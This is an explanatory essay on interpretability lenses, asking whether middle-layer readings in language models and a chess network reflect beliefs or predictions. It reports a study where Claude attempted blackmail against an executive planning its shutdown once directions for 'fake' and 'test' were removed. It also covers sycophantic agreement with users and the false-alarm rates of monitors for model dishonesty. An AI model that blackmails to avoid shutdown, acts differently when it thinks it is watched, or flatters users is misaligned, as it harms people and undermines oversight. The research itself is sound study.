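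A direction could affect both the lens and the model's output but in different ways, so a second test checked whether the two shift the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the team took the ten most influential directions and replaced the state's content along them with content from another randomly chosen text. They compared the resulting changes in the lens and the output using a cosine computed from log probabilities. Suppose there are three words with equal weight, and the replacement doubles the odds of "dog" against each of the others in the lens. The cosine is 1 if the same happens in the output, and −0.5 if the odds of "cat" double instead. On average the agreement was higher at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

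So in these small models, the tuned lens mostly relied on features that the model also relied on, at least at the layer with the 0.89 result. That result is an average over many texts, and it concerns directions rather than individual predictions. For example, a direction might encode that a text is about France. The lens could use it to raise the probability of "Paris", while a later layer uses it to look up French history. Erasing the direction would disrupt both uses. So if the lens gives "Rome" a probability of 0.73 on a particular text, neither test shows whether any later layer responds to that estimate.

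### Later layers that fill the gap

Erasure can also understate how much a network uses some content, because later layers can compensate for what was removed. Other heads did this when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the "Mary" circuit. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of "Mary", and removing it causes a later head to add 2.5 more than usual. The score falls by only 0.5, a sixth of the component's normal contribution. Because of this effect, which researchers call *self-repair*, a small change after erasure is weak evidence that the network ignores the content.

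Nanda points out that the direction a lens supplies may match the network's own only roughly, in which case erasing it leaves part of the content behind. A large effect may show only that the state no longer resembles anything the later layers received in training.

Replacing one content with another is a more specific test. A model that stops answering "8" after an intervention may simply be damaged, but damage is a poor explanation if the model starts answering "6" when experimenters replace its representation of a spider with that of an ant.

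### Words that are neither input nor output

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) relies heavily on such exchanges. To find content that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to, the team used the Jacobian lens, which takes into account later outputs as well as the next word. They ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated important ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Depths are given as percentages of the whole network.

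In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, and switched to the next fragment, "edly", only in the final layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readings at the same place went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven". Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared in the readings.

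Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranked 21 first at a depth of about 71%, 42 about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the last layers, which is the order in which a person would compute them.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article, gives a similar example from Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, although "has Spiders" would be an odd continuation. The logit lens gave continuations such as "been" and "a" at lower layers, "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This is only one prompt, but someone outside Anthropic ran the test on a model that anyone can download.

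### Swapping one word for another

The Jacobian lens supplies a direction for every token, and Gurnee and colleagues used pairs of these directions to swap concepts. Let *V* be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for the old word and the new one. Then

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\pi(c) - c\big)$$

where *V*<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse, which extracts the amount of each direction in *h*, and π exchanges the two amounts. If a state contains 3 of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby", the new state contains 0.5 and 3. Everything outside the plane of the two directions stays as it was.

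The swap was first used in a report task, in which Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It named soccer before the swap and rugby after it. Across fourteen such categories, the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, though none of these items had been in the top ten beforehand.

The team then tested whether swaps depend on the lens directions or work with any representation of the concept. They built a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging the states from which the model begins to answer "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into the part that a mixture of 16 lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to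 the same size, succeeded in 5%.

Even the 5% depended on the lens directions. When the team held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer and at every position, the remainder had no effect. Later layers had apparently used it to rebuild the concept in the form that the lens reads, which is similar to self-repair. Without holding those coordinates fixed, the team would have counted the remainder as a separate route to the answer.

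Swaps also changed conclusions the model drew from something it never mentioned. The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". On 50 questions with one unspoken step, swapping that step for a random alternative of the same kind made the answer that matched the alternative rank first in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

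In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the unspoken step took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained a little of "8", and the swap worked by supplying that answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The team also repeated the split into two parts with vectors for the unspoken steps. The part that the lens captures changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. The remainder changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% with the lens coordinates held fixed.

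The model can use the same content for several purposes. When the team replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Stich requires beliefs to be widely used in inference, and this result resembles such use. But across sixteen types of question, the swap put the right answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number words don't match how the model represents them.

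For many of these words, then, the comparison with a scoreboard fails. Later layers do use them.

### A replication on Qwen

Nanda, who runs a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the Jacobian lens gives partial access to it. He finds the swaps persuasive, and also the order of 21, 42 and 49, particularly because a method that doesn't use the lens found the same layers. He expects the lens to miss important content and to produce false positives, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

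Nanda's own team, using Qwen 3.6 27B, reproduced the experiments on reporting a concept (with a weak effect), holding a concept in mind, several languages and misspelled words. It could not reproduce the experiments on planning rhymes and arithmetic. Nanda thinks this may be because the experimenters made a mistake or because the model is weaker.

On questions with an unspoken step, the swap at first seemed to work on Qwen too, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. "Paris" may lie close to "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, so a model could represent Frenchness and the request for a capital in parallel and add them. It would then reach "Paris" without first computing "France" as an intermediate step. Swapping "France" would still work because it would change the sum. The difference in depth is evidence against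 this explanation for Claude, but there is no evidence against it yet for Qwen.

### Content the task does not use

A word can appear in the lens without having any bearing on what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks on eight passages whose language was evident but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in every task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model at the positions of the question. When asked to name the language, the model now said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

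The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model could still have taken the language from it. That was also true when the model had to name the language, yet its answer then followed the swap. Whether the model uses the decoded word therefore depends on the task, and the decoded word alone doesn't show whether the model is using it.

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from "46" to "65".

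Deleting lens content in bulk gives an idea of how much the model uses it. At each position, over a band of layers, the team removed the ten strongest lens directions. In the heaviest version, accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification barely fell. On ordinary text, most next-word predictions changed much less than they did on those questions. The experiment can't show whether early next-word predictions matter to the later layers, because the team spared the ten words that the intact model ranked highest as its next token. If a middle layer already held the final prediction, the deletion left it in place.

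Content that the lens misses may also have its own effects. In a short forum post from July 2026, Viswanath describes injecting the two parts of a concept vector separately. The model reported the part that the lens captures and denied noticing the rest, but the rest still influenced its behaviour. A different tool, which translates hidden states into free text, detected the part that the lens missed. The post is a first report, and it fits the line-width result better than the 5% from the swaps, perhaps because steering behaviour is easier than making the model produce a particular word.

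### An intermediate step is not an early answer

The successive values in the square-root program are rough estimates of its final answer, but 21 is the exact value of 4 + 17, not a rough estimate of 49. The model would go wrong if it moved 21 closer to 49 before doubling it. Similarly, "orange" is not a first attempt at "edly". The argument from gradual refinement depends on each decoded prediction being an earlier estimate of what the last layer estimates, which is false for readings like these.

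A plot of the distance to the output would hide this. The divergence falls as the reading changes from 21 to 42 to 49 and ends up matching the output. The curve could look like an estimate converging, even though each earlier value was the correct value of a different quantity.

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens's top words rarely match the model's next token until the last few layers, where the match rate rises steeply. Gurnee and colleagues place this change about 92% of the way through the model and call the layers after it "motor" layers because they prepare the output. They acknowledge that they chose the boundary by inspecting the data, not from a principled definition, and that next-token predictions sometimes appear earlier.

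The tuned lens gave quite different results on the same network. On the Mars question, it gave "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, it recovered fewer of those concepts than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens. It found almost none in the poems and word associations, where the next token at the measured position was a line break or a full stop. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens skips ahead to the output.

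The tuned lens's directions also had less effect on the model's output. On questions with an unspoken step, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as erasing the tuned lens's. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.89 in Pythia, which compares only the directions the tuned lens found. Among those, the ones it used most tended to affect the model's output most, but another lens could still find directions with a larger effect.

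*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues, however, that the lens is itself biased towards slow features, which persist from one position to the next and affect the output in a similar way across contexts. Tests on several open models support this. Next-word predictions usually change at every position, so a lens that averages over all later positions will tend to miss them. Yan and colleagues propose excluding each position's effect on itself from the average, to keep only the longer-lasting concepts.

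So the lens would show few next-word predictions even if the middle layers were full of them. But its averaging alone doesn't explain the intermediate steps, because the logit lens, which uses no averaging or training, also shows "Mars", "nine" and "seven" in the later middle layers. The evidence supports the claim that much of the content in the middle layers is not a prediction, though predictions could be there as well.

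A decoded word is not always a prediction of what the model will say. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe an experiment that shows this in their contribution to a set of invited responses, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one task it had to name the country described, and in the other it had to name any other country. Removing the "France" direction in the later middle layers made "France" less likely in both tasks, as expected if those layers prepare the answer. Removing it in the earlier middle layers barely affected the first task, but in the second the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often, so the state that decodes to "France" was helping the model avoid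 saying it.

### A word asserts nothing

"France" in that experiment could be part of a judgement that the passage is about France, but it could equally be the topic or an item on a list of forbidden answers. Anthropic's summary describes an active word as something the model has "on its mind", which suits the evidence because people can have something on their minds while believing it, doubting it or trying to forget it. When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when nobody had mentioned it.

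The swap from "France" to "China" is best understood as a change of topic. After it, the model completed "The capital of France is" with "Beijing". The model answered the question for China, using its stored information about that country, so it would be odd to say it had come to believe that Beijing is the capital of France. "France" determined which country the later layers looked up, much as the 4 in √4 determines which root a calculator computes.

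"Spider" is a stronger candidate for a belief. The prompt doesn't contain the word, the model has to work it out, and the number of legs follows from it. A judgement that the animal is a spider would explain all this, but a supposition could produce the same pattern. Given the prompt "Suppose that ants spun webs and spiders did not. The number of legs on the animal that spins webs would be", a model that handled it well would presumably have "ant" active and answer "6", without judging that ants spin webs. Exchanging "ant" for "spider" should then give "8". The swap changes the answer in both cases, so it can't distinguish a judgement from a supposition. One would have to test whether "ant" also affected the model's answer when asked which animals really spin webs. This is the kind of reliance that Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use.

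The readings also leave out how words fit together. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the content as a bag of concepts. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the spider has the legs. It can show only concepts that have a single token, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and some readings make no sense. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness, in the same set of responses, suggest that the model's real vocabulary may be different. It might have one representation for a dog that does something and another for a dog that something happens to, and the lens would show "dog" for both. If they are right, the network may represent something closer to a proposition than the lens can display, and the lack of sentences in the readings is not evidence against this.

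Butlin and his co-authors also separate the claim that some representations are available for report and reasoning from the claim that these representations form a single stream. They find the first claim well supported and the second still open. The directions useful for arithmetic and those useful for fiction, for example, might work through separate mechanisms and hardly affect one another. The second claim matters for Stich's test because representations confined to separate mechanisms would fail it.

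Some decoded words resemble judgements. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model writes anything, the lens shows "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about thirty such words, the share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 before. A belief that the scenario was staged would explain this pattern well, because the context shows what "fake" refers to and it makes sense that a model would act differently without that belief.

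Nanda is cautious about this result because the intervention may have made the model less likely to write words like "test" in its reasoning, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. He still expects a real effect in the same direction, since the intact model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it wrote nothing about a test.

Other decoded words are closer to intentions. In a simple game with two options, the lens showed "switch" or "repeat" at the end of the prompt, depending on how the previous round had gone. Swapping the two strategies reversed the model's choice. "Switch" is a plan, which can be good or bad but not true or false.

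### English words in a Chinese sentence

Multilingual models provide a second test of whether decoded words are predictions. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"). At the middle layers, the Jacobian lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside 大. If "big" were the model's belief about the next token, that belief would be mistaken, because an English word is unlikely to come next. The later layers would then have to correct it.

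*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that models process other languages through English in their middle layers, and that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese depending on the language they have to produce. Some people describe this as thinking in English. Alternatively, the middle layers may represent a language-independent concept that happens to score highest on an English word.

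An example shows how the second could happen. Let the first number in a state stand for the concept of bigness and the second for the output language, with positive values for Chinese. Suppose the unembedding rows are (1.2, −1) for "big" and (1, 1) for 大. A middle state of (2, 0) represents bigness but contains nothing about the language. The scores are 2.4 for "big" and 2 for 大, so the lens gives "big" a probability of 60%. If a later layer adds (0, 2), the scores become 0.4 and 4, and 大 has a probability of 97%. The top word changes from English to Chinese although no layer represented an English word as coming next.

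Nanda raises a similar worry about the evidence. The vectors for a word and its translation are probably similar, and those for English words may be somewhat longer because English is common in the training text. English words would then fill the top of any ranked list. On balance, he still thinks Claude represents things in English by default, and he suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of languages. His team reproduced both the multilingual readings and the interventions on Qwen.

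The swap is more informative than the list. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the model's answer changed from 大 to 长, the Chinese word for "long". If the middle layers had held a forecast of the English word "big", replacing it with a forecast of "long" should have made the model more likely to write "long". It wrote Chinese. The later layers treated the English direction as the meaning to express and took the language from somewhere else. (The word "Chinese" was in the readings too.)

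Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar pattern with alphabets. They asked Llama-2-13B to rewrite the word for "tiger" from Malayalam script in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In the middle and upper layers, the logit lens showed the word's syllables in Latin letters, "ka", "adu" and "va", before the Devanagari characters appeared. They chose this model for the illustration because its vocabulary has single tokens for Devanagari characters, whereas newer models such as Llama 3 split them into bytes, so the lens returns fragments. Across several models and five target scripts, Latin spellings came first in the decoded predictions at a noticeable share of steps.

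The choice of script seems to happen late and in few places. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team ran the same Hindi prompts in Devanagari and in Latin letters, and copied the outputs of five attention heads, most of them in later layers, from the Devanagari runs into the Latin ones. The model switched to Devanagari in every case when the copying continued throughout the answer, and in 36% of cases when it covered only the first token. In a separate experiment, adding a single direction at each layer changed the script of an answer while largely preserving its meaning. A trajectory that runs from "ka" to the corresponding Devanagari letter may therefore record a choice of script rather than a change of belief about the answer, even though a lens displays it as one prediction replacing another.

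## When a middle layer has the right answer and the output does not

When a middle layer decodes to a word in Latin letters and a later layer decodes to the same word in Devanagari, neither reading is a mistake. It is more tempting to read a middle layer's prediction as a belief when that prediction is correct and the model's output is wrong, because the model then seems to have known better. The most detailed study of this pattern uses chess puzzles, each of which has a single clearly winning line.

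### Forgotten solutions in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built around a transformer. Given a position, the network computes a *policy* (a probability for each legal move) and a *value* (the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss). The engine normally uses both to guide a search through possible continuations, but the network also plays well without the search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied the logit lens to the policy of a version with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14.

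The lens suits this network better than it suits a language model in one respect, which is that it can't miss information held at another position. The network has one hidden state for each of the 64 squares, and both the network's policy and the lens's prediction are computed from all of them. Because the network rescales the running sum after every addition, the lens sets the later updates to zero but keeps the later rescalings. The lens has no trained parts. A tuned lens would be unsuitable because its training penalizes disagreements with the output, which the team was looking for.

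To check that the decoded moves made sense, the team had the layers play against one another, each choosing the move that the lens ranked first. The moves decoded before layer 0 earned an Elo rating of 351. Layer 5 reached 993, layer 10 reached 1,082, layer 13 reached 1,670 and the full network reached 2,268. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. More than half of the improvement came from the last four layers.

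The decoded moves got better without steadily approaching the final answer. *Kendall's τ* compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The τ between the decoded ranking of moves and the final ranking stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only from about layer 12. In one puzzle, Black can force mate by giving up a knight. Before any layer has run, the lens favours queen moves, and early layers favour captures. A check that loses the queen leads at layers 9 and 10 with just under 50%, and a rook move leads at layer 12 with 52%. The knight sacrifice leads from layer 13 and reaches 88% in the output. The rook move is not a rougher version of the knight sacrifice, so the argument from gradual refinement applies poorly here.

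In other puzzles, the correct first move leads at some earlier layer but not in the output. The team selected these *forgotten puzzles* from about 900,000 on the website Lichess. They kept only puzzles that were hard for a weaker network and in which the opponent's reply was nearly forced. The full network also had to give each later move of the solution more than 50% probability once the earlier moves were on the board. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met similar criteria. The pattern also appeared in several other Leela networks.

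Sometimes the correct move falls just short of first place in the output. In one puzzle with a forced mate in two, the correct move was a queen sacrifice, which ranked first from layer 8 to layer 13, where its probability was 57%. In the output its probability was 35.99%, slightly below the 36.12% for a pawn move that gives up the win.

### Whether the network still looks ahead

A middle layer could find a solution by luck. About three quarters of the forgotten solutions begin with a check, and a similar share begin with a capture, so a layer that just ranks such moves highly will sometimes be right. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues showed that the network looks ahead in puzzles it solves, representing the player's second move and using it to choose the first. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on forgotten puzzles.

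In one test, researchers altered the board slightly so that the solution no longer worked, ran the network on it, and copied the network's internal state for a single square into its run on the real position. If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's second move lands should matter. In 85.9% of the 5,597 suitable puzzles, copying the state for this square lowered the odds of the solution by a larger amount than 95% of copies at random squares did.

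An attention head in layer 12 passes information from that square to the square where the first move lands. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, zeroing the weight that links these two squares affected the solution more than zeroing the other 4,095. Probes also recovered the player's second move from the hidden states with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones.

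Although these results show that look-ahead takes place, a middle layer might still have ranked the solution first for another reason. To test this, the team took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the solution led at layer 13, and removed the one weight. The solution lost its lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the team removed all the other weights instead. When they also removed the corresponding weight of a head in layer 13, the share rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control that removed each head's strongest other weight. The 29.9% and 44.4% are lower bounds on how often the lead depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes. The earlier solution therefore came from something like calculation in a good part of these puzzles, but in the rest it may have come from a preference for checks and captures that happened to favor the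 right move.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network preferred. This may not show that the network believed the correct move was best when it faced the puzzle, because the comparison uses two later positions, which the network received as new inputs with the move already made. In the puzzle position itself, the value output gives a win a 21.6% chance on average, a draw 42.1% and a loss 36.3%. In solved puzzles, it gives a win 63.0%. If a chess player misses a winning sacrifice but recognizes its strength as soon as someone else plays it, few people would say she believed all along that it was best.

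However, the value output is computed from the states after the last layer, so a middle layer could have represented the position as won. Applying the value output to the layer where the solution ranks first would test this.

### What replaces the solution

The solution still leads after the last layer's attention in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, so in most cases the last MLP removes it. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution gives up material, and in 68.3% the network preferred a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used the scoring terms of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which rate features such as the safety of a king. If a move *m* changes such a rating by Δ*c*<sub>m</sub>, the preference of layer ℓ for the feature is the average change under its decoded policy π<sub>ℓ</sub>:

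$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The team then pushed the hidden states against this preference. They calculated the direction *v* in which a small change to the state most increases the full network's preference for a feature, and added a multiple of it at every square:

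$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

where *n̄* is the average length of the state at that layer. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network then solved 519 more and lost 129 it had solved before. Applied to the forgotten puzzles outside that set, the same setting recovered 71.7%. Random directions did far less, even when the team chose the best strength for each.

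This is good evidence that a preference for safety helps to suppress the solutions. The push may do more than restore what a middle layer had found, because it also produced solutions to 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. It may partly encourage attacking play in general, which suits puzzles. The team checked whether it merely promoted captures, checks and sacrifices. Features more closely tied to such moves tended to work better, but three of the four safety features worked better than expected from their tie to these moves.

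The training objective does not explain the lost solutions. Leela's developers train the policy to match the moves that its search visits most. On the forgotten puzzles, this search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move on average. The last layer moved the policy away from that target in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but moved it closer in more than 90% of solved puzzles. The network seems to have learned a rule that usually helps but fails in unusual positions.

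### Examples with the wrong labels

The idea that a language model knows one thing and says another has an older source in *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). The team gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, followed by a new case. The labels were all correct in one condition and consistently wrong in another, with positive reviews labelled negative and vice versa. The team tested eleven models, including the open model GPT-J (2021), on fourteen datasets and used the logit lens to read the prediction at every layer.

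In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong labels. In GPT-J, it diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset, after which it kept rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. Stopping after layer 16 gave an average accuracy of 47.7% with wrong labels, compared with 37.4% for the full model, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only about 1.5 percentage points. The gain from stopping early was much smaller in GPT2-XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points).

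Removing only the late attention heads of GPT-J helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late MLPs barely helped. The team then looked for heads that attend to and copy the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case. They picked five such heads using a separate toy task. Removing these heads narrowed the gap between the two conditions by an average of 38.9% across the fourteen datasets, while removing five random heads did little. Each of the five heads raised the wrong label's score relative to the right label's by an average of 6.5, compared with about zero for random heads.

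Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens works poorly. On a test of how two sentences relate, accuracy with wrong labels peaked at 40 to 45% in an earlier layer and fell to chance at the output.

Three points count against Halawi and colleagues' initial conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer but imitates the examples and "says" the wrong one. An accuracy of 47.7% shows only modest knowledge. Stopping early also helped on most datasets when the labels were correct, so the late layers can do harm even when there are no false labels to imitate. Most importantly, after 40 examples in which every positive review is labeled "negative", the best prediction for the next positive review is "negative". If a decoded prediction is a credence about the next token, the middle layer was mistaken and the output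 corrected it.

### Letters the model can spell but not count

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models from 2024 how many times a letter occurs in a word. The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. Yet at most layers, linear probes recovered the correct count from the state at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy, even for words left out of the probes' training data. The paper concludes that the models often compute the right answer but late components suppress it.

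The probes don't establish that the models had computed an answer. Someone who can spell "distribution" has the information needed to count its three *i*'s, but may never have counted them. A probe trained on thousands of words with known counts can do the counting itself. The probes for the Qwen model that the team examined most closely were less accurate at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

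The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. At each layer, Datta and colleagues subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the count the model finally gave. This gap grew in the last layers, but they averaged it over about 100 letter-counting questions that the model got wrong, where it has to be positive at the end. Suppose a middle layer gives "1", "2" and "3" a probability of 0.3 each, and the output gives them 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15 whatever the word. For a word that contains the letter twice, the gap grows from 0 to 0.45, which looks like suppression of "2" even though the middle layer had no preference for it. For a word that contains the letter once, the same change raises the probability of the correct answer, but the average leaves those words out.

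Copying the outputs of individual heads between runs gave more direct evidence. In one Qwen model, a late head consistently reduced support for the correct count, much as the negative name movers reduce support for "Mary". Some suppression therefore seems to occur, but it is much less certain that it overrides an answer the model would otherwise have given.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions, with or without an opening remark such as "I believe the right answer is B". The remark always named a wrong option, and the models chose that option in 63.7% of cases on average.

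To find out where this happens in Llama 3.1 8B, the team rescaled the logit lens scores of the four options at each layer so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Up to about layer 10, neither the correct option nor the user's option stood out, with or without the remark. Between layers 16 and 19, the scores came to favour the correct option without the remark and the user's option with it. The rescaling can exaggerate small differences, since scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

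When the prompt includes the user's opinion, the model in this study "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer" at any layer, so later layers have no correct answer to override within that run. The opinion changes the answer relative to a different run, in which the user gave none. Sandmann and colleagues cite the study as a case in which later layers override a correct answer that was decodable earlier, but the results don't quite show that.

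The team also copied hidden states between runs with and without the remark. Copying from a run without the remark reduced agreement by 36% in Llama, and copying the other way induced it. However, they copied the states at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the state already largely determines the answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about where the preference arises.

### Right answers by luck

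Anyone who looks through enough layers for a correct answer will often find one. Suppose that each of five middle layers picks one of four options at random. The chance that at least one of them picks the right option is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 = \tfrac{781}{1024} \approx 0.76$$

If five middle layers and the output each guess independently at random among four options, at least one middle layer will pick the right answer in 76% of the questions that the model gets wrong. With fifteen middle layers, the figure is about 99%. Any particular wrong option would appear among the layers just as often, but researchers rarely look for it. Neighbouring layers of real networks tend to agree, which leaves fewer separate chances to be right but does not remove the bias from checking many layers.

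Choosing the best layer for a whole test has a similar effect. If 30 layers guess independently on 100 yes-or-no questions, each is right about half the time, but the best of them should score about 60%.

The simplest control is to use one layer for all questions and to choose it in advance or on separate data. *Overthinking the Truth* comes close to this. GPT-J stopped after layer 16 beat the full model on all but one dataset, which is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of layer. The result for the five heads is even better controlled, because the team chose the heads on one task, tested them on others and compared them with random heads.

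The chess study is more vulnerable to luck, since a puzzle counts as forgotten if the solution ranked first at any of 15 earlier readings. In a position with 30 legal moves, 15 independent random choices would include the solution 40% of the time. At layer 13 alone, the solution ranks first in 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Even this smaller number doesn't rule out luck, because the team selected the puzzles for having a correct reading at some earlier layer. The look-ahead tests are stronger evidence against luck, because a lucky guess at layer 13 would be unlikely to depend so heavily on the one attention weight that carries information about the player's second move. The steering result also avoids this objection, since the team chose the setting on other puzzles.

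The counting study has no comparable safeguard. Its probes were tested on new words, which rules out memorization, but its lens results come only from cases where the model answered incorrectly. Datta and colleagues also didn't use control tasks, which measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. In the sycophancy study, the effect of the remark doesn't depend on the choice of layer, but that study has no correct middle-layer answer to explain.

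### A belief overridden or components in competition

Luck can't explain all the forgotten puzzles, so we still have to ask whether the network believed the solutions it dropped were correct. A nervous player may calculate that a sacrifice wins and still play safe. We would say she believed the sacrifice was winning, because she would say so if asked and would bet on it. The look-ahead tests show that Leela does something like her calculation.

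The rest of the comparison works less well. Over all forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the solution is 26% at layer 13 and 16% in the output, so the typical case looks little like abandoning a firm conviction. The network's value output, the closest thing to its own estimate of its prospects, on average assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win.

A description of competing components fits the evidence better. Some attention heads raise the scores of moves that do well a few steps ahead. Other components, including the last MLP, raise the scores of moves that are usually safe. In most positions this improves the result. In solved puzzles, for example, the median probability of the solution rises from 47% at layer 13 to 80% in the output. In forgotten puzzles, the two influences favor different moves, and the safe move ends up with the higher total score. If a company's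 sales department forecasts a good year and its finance department forecasts a bad one, the company has no view of its own until it combines the two forecasts.

This account also explains why steering solved puzzles that no layer had solved. If the solution already had some support, weakening its competitors could put it first even though it had not ranked first at any layer. Datta and colleagues likewise describe the models they studied as holding correct and incorrect hypotheses at once and reweighting them, although they also say that the models compute the correct answer and fail to express it.

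Someone could still attribute a belief to the whole engine, including its search. When Leela's search examined up to eight positions, the engine played the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with up to 2,048 positions it did so in 99.1%. The search tries the sacrifice, and the value output is then high for the resulting position. Given time, the engine will nearly always find the winning move. This is a reason to ascribe the belief to the engine after its search, but not to layer 13.

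### When a middle layer is evidence of dishonesty

A person misreports if she says something other than what she believes. If middle layers revealed what a model believes, a monitor could detect misreporting by comparing them with the output. But this comparison can't be the whole test, because it would often flag the chess network, which has nobody to deceive.

A monitor that flagged a wrong output as a lie whenever any layer had the right answer would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers, of which 10 are lies and 990 are honest mistakes, and the monitor catches every lie. If middle layers produce right answers by chance as often as in the five-layer example, the monitor also flags about 755 of the honest mistakes. Only 10 of its roughly 765 alarms, or 1.3%, would be for lies.

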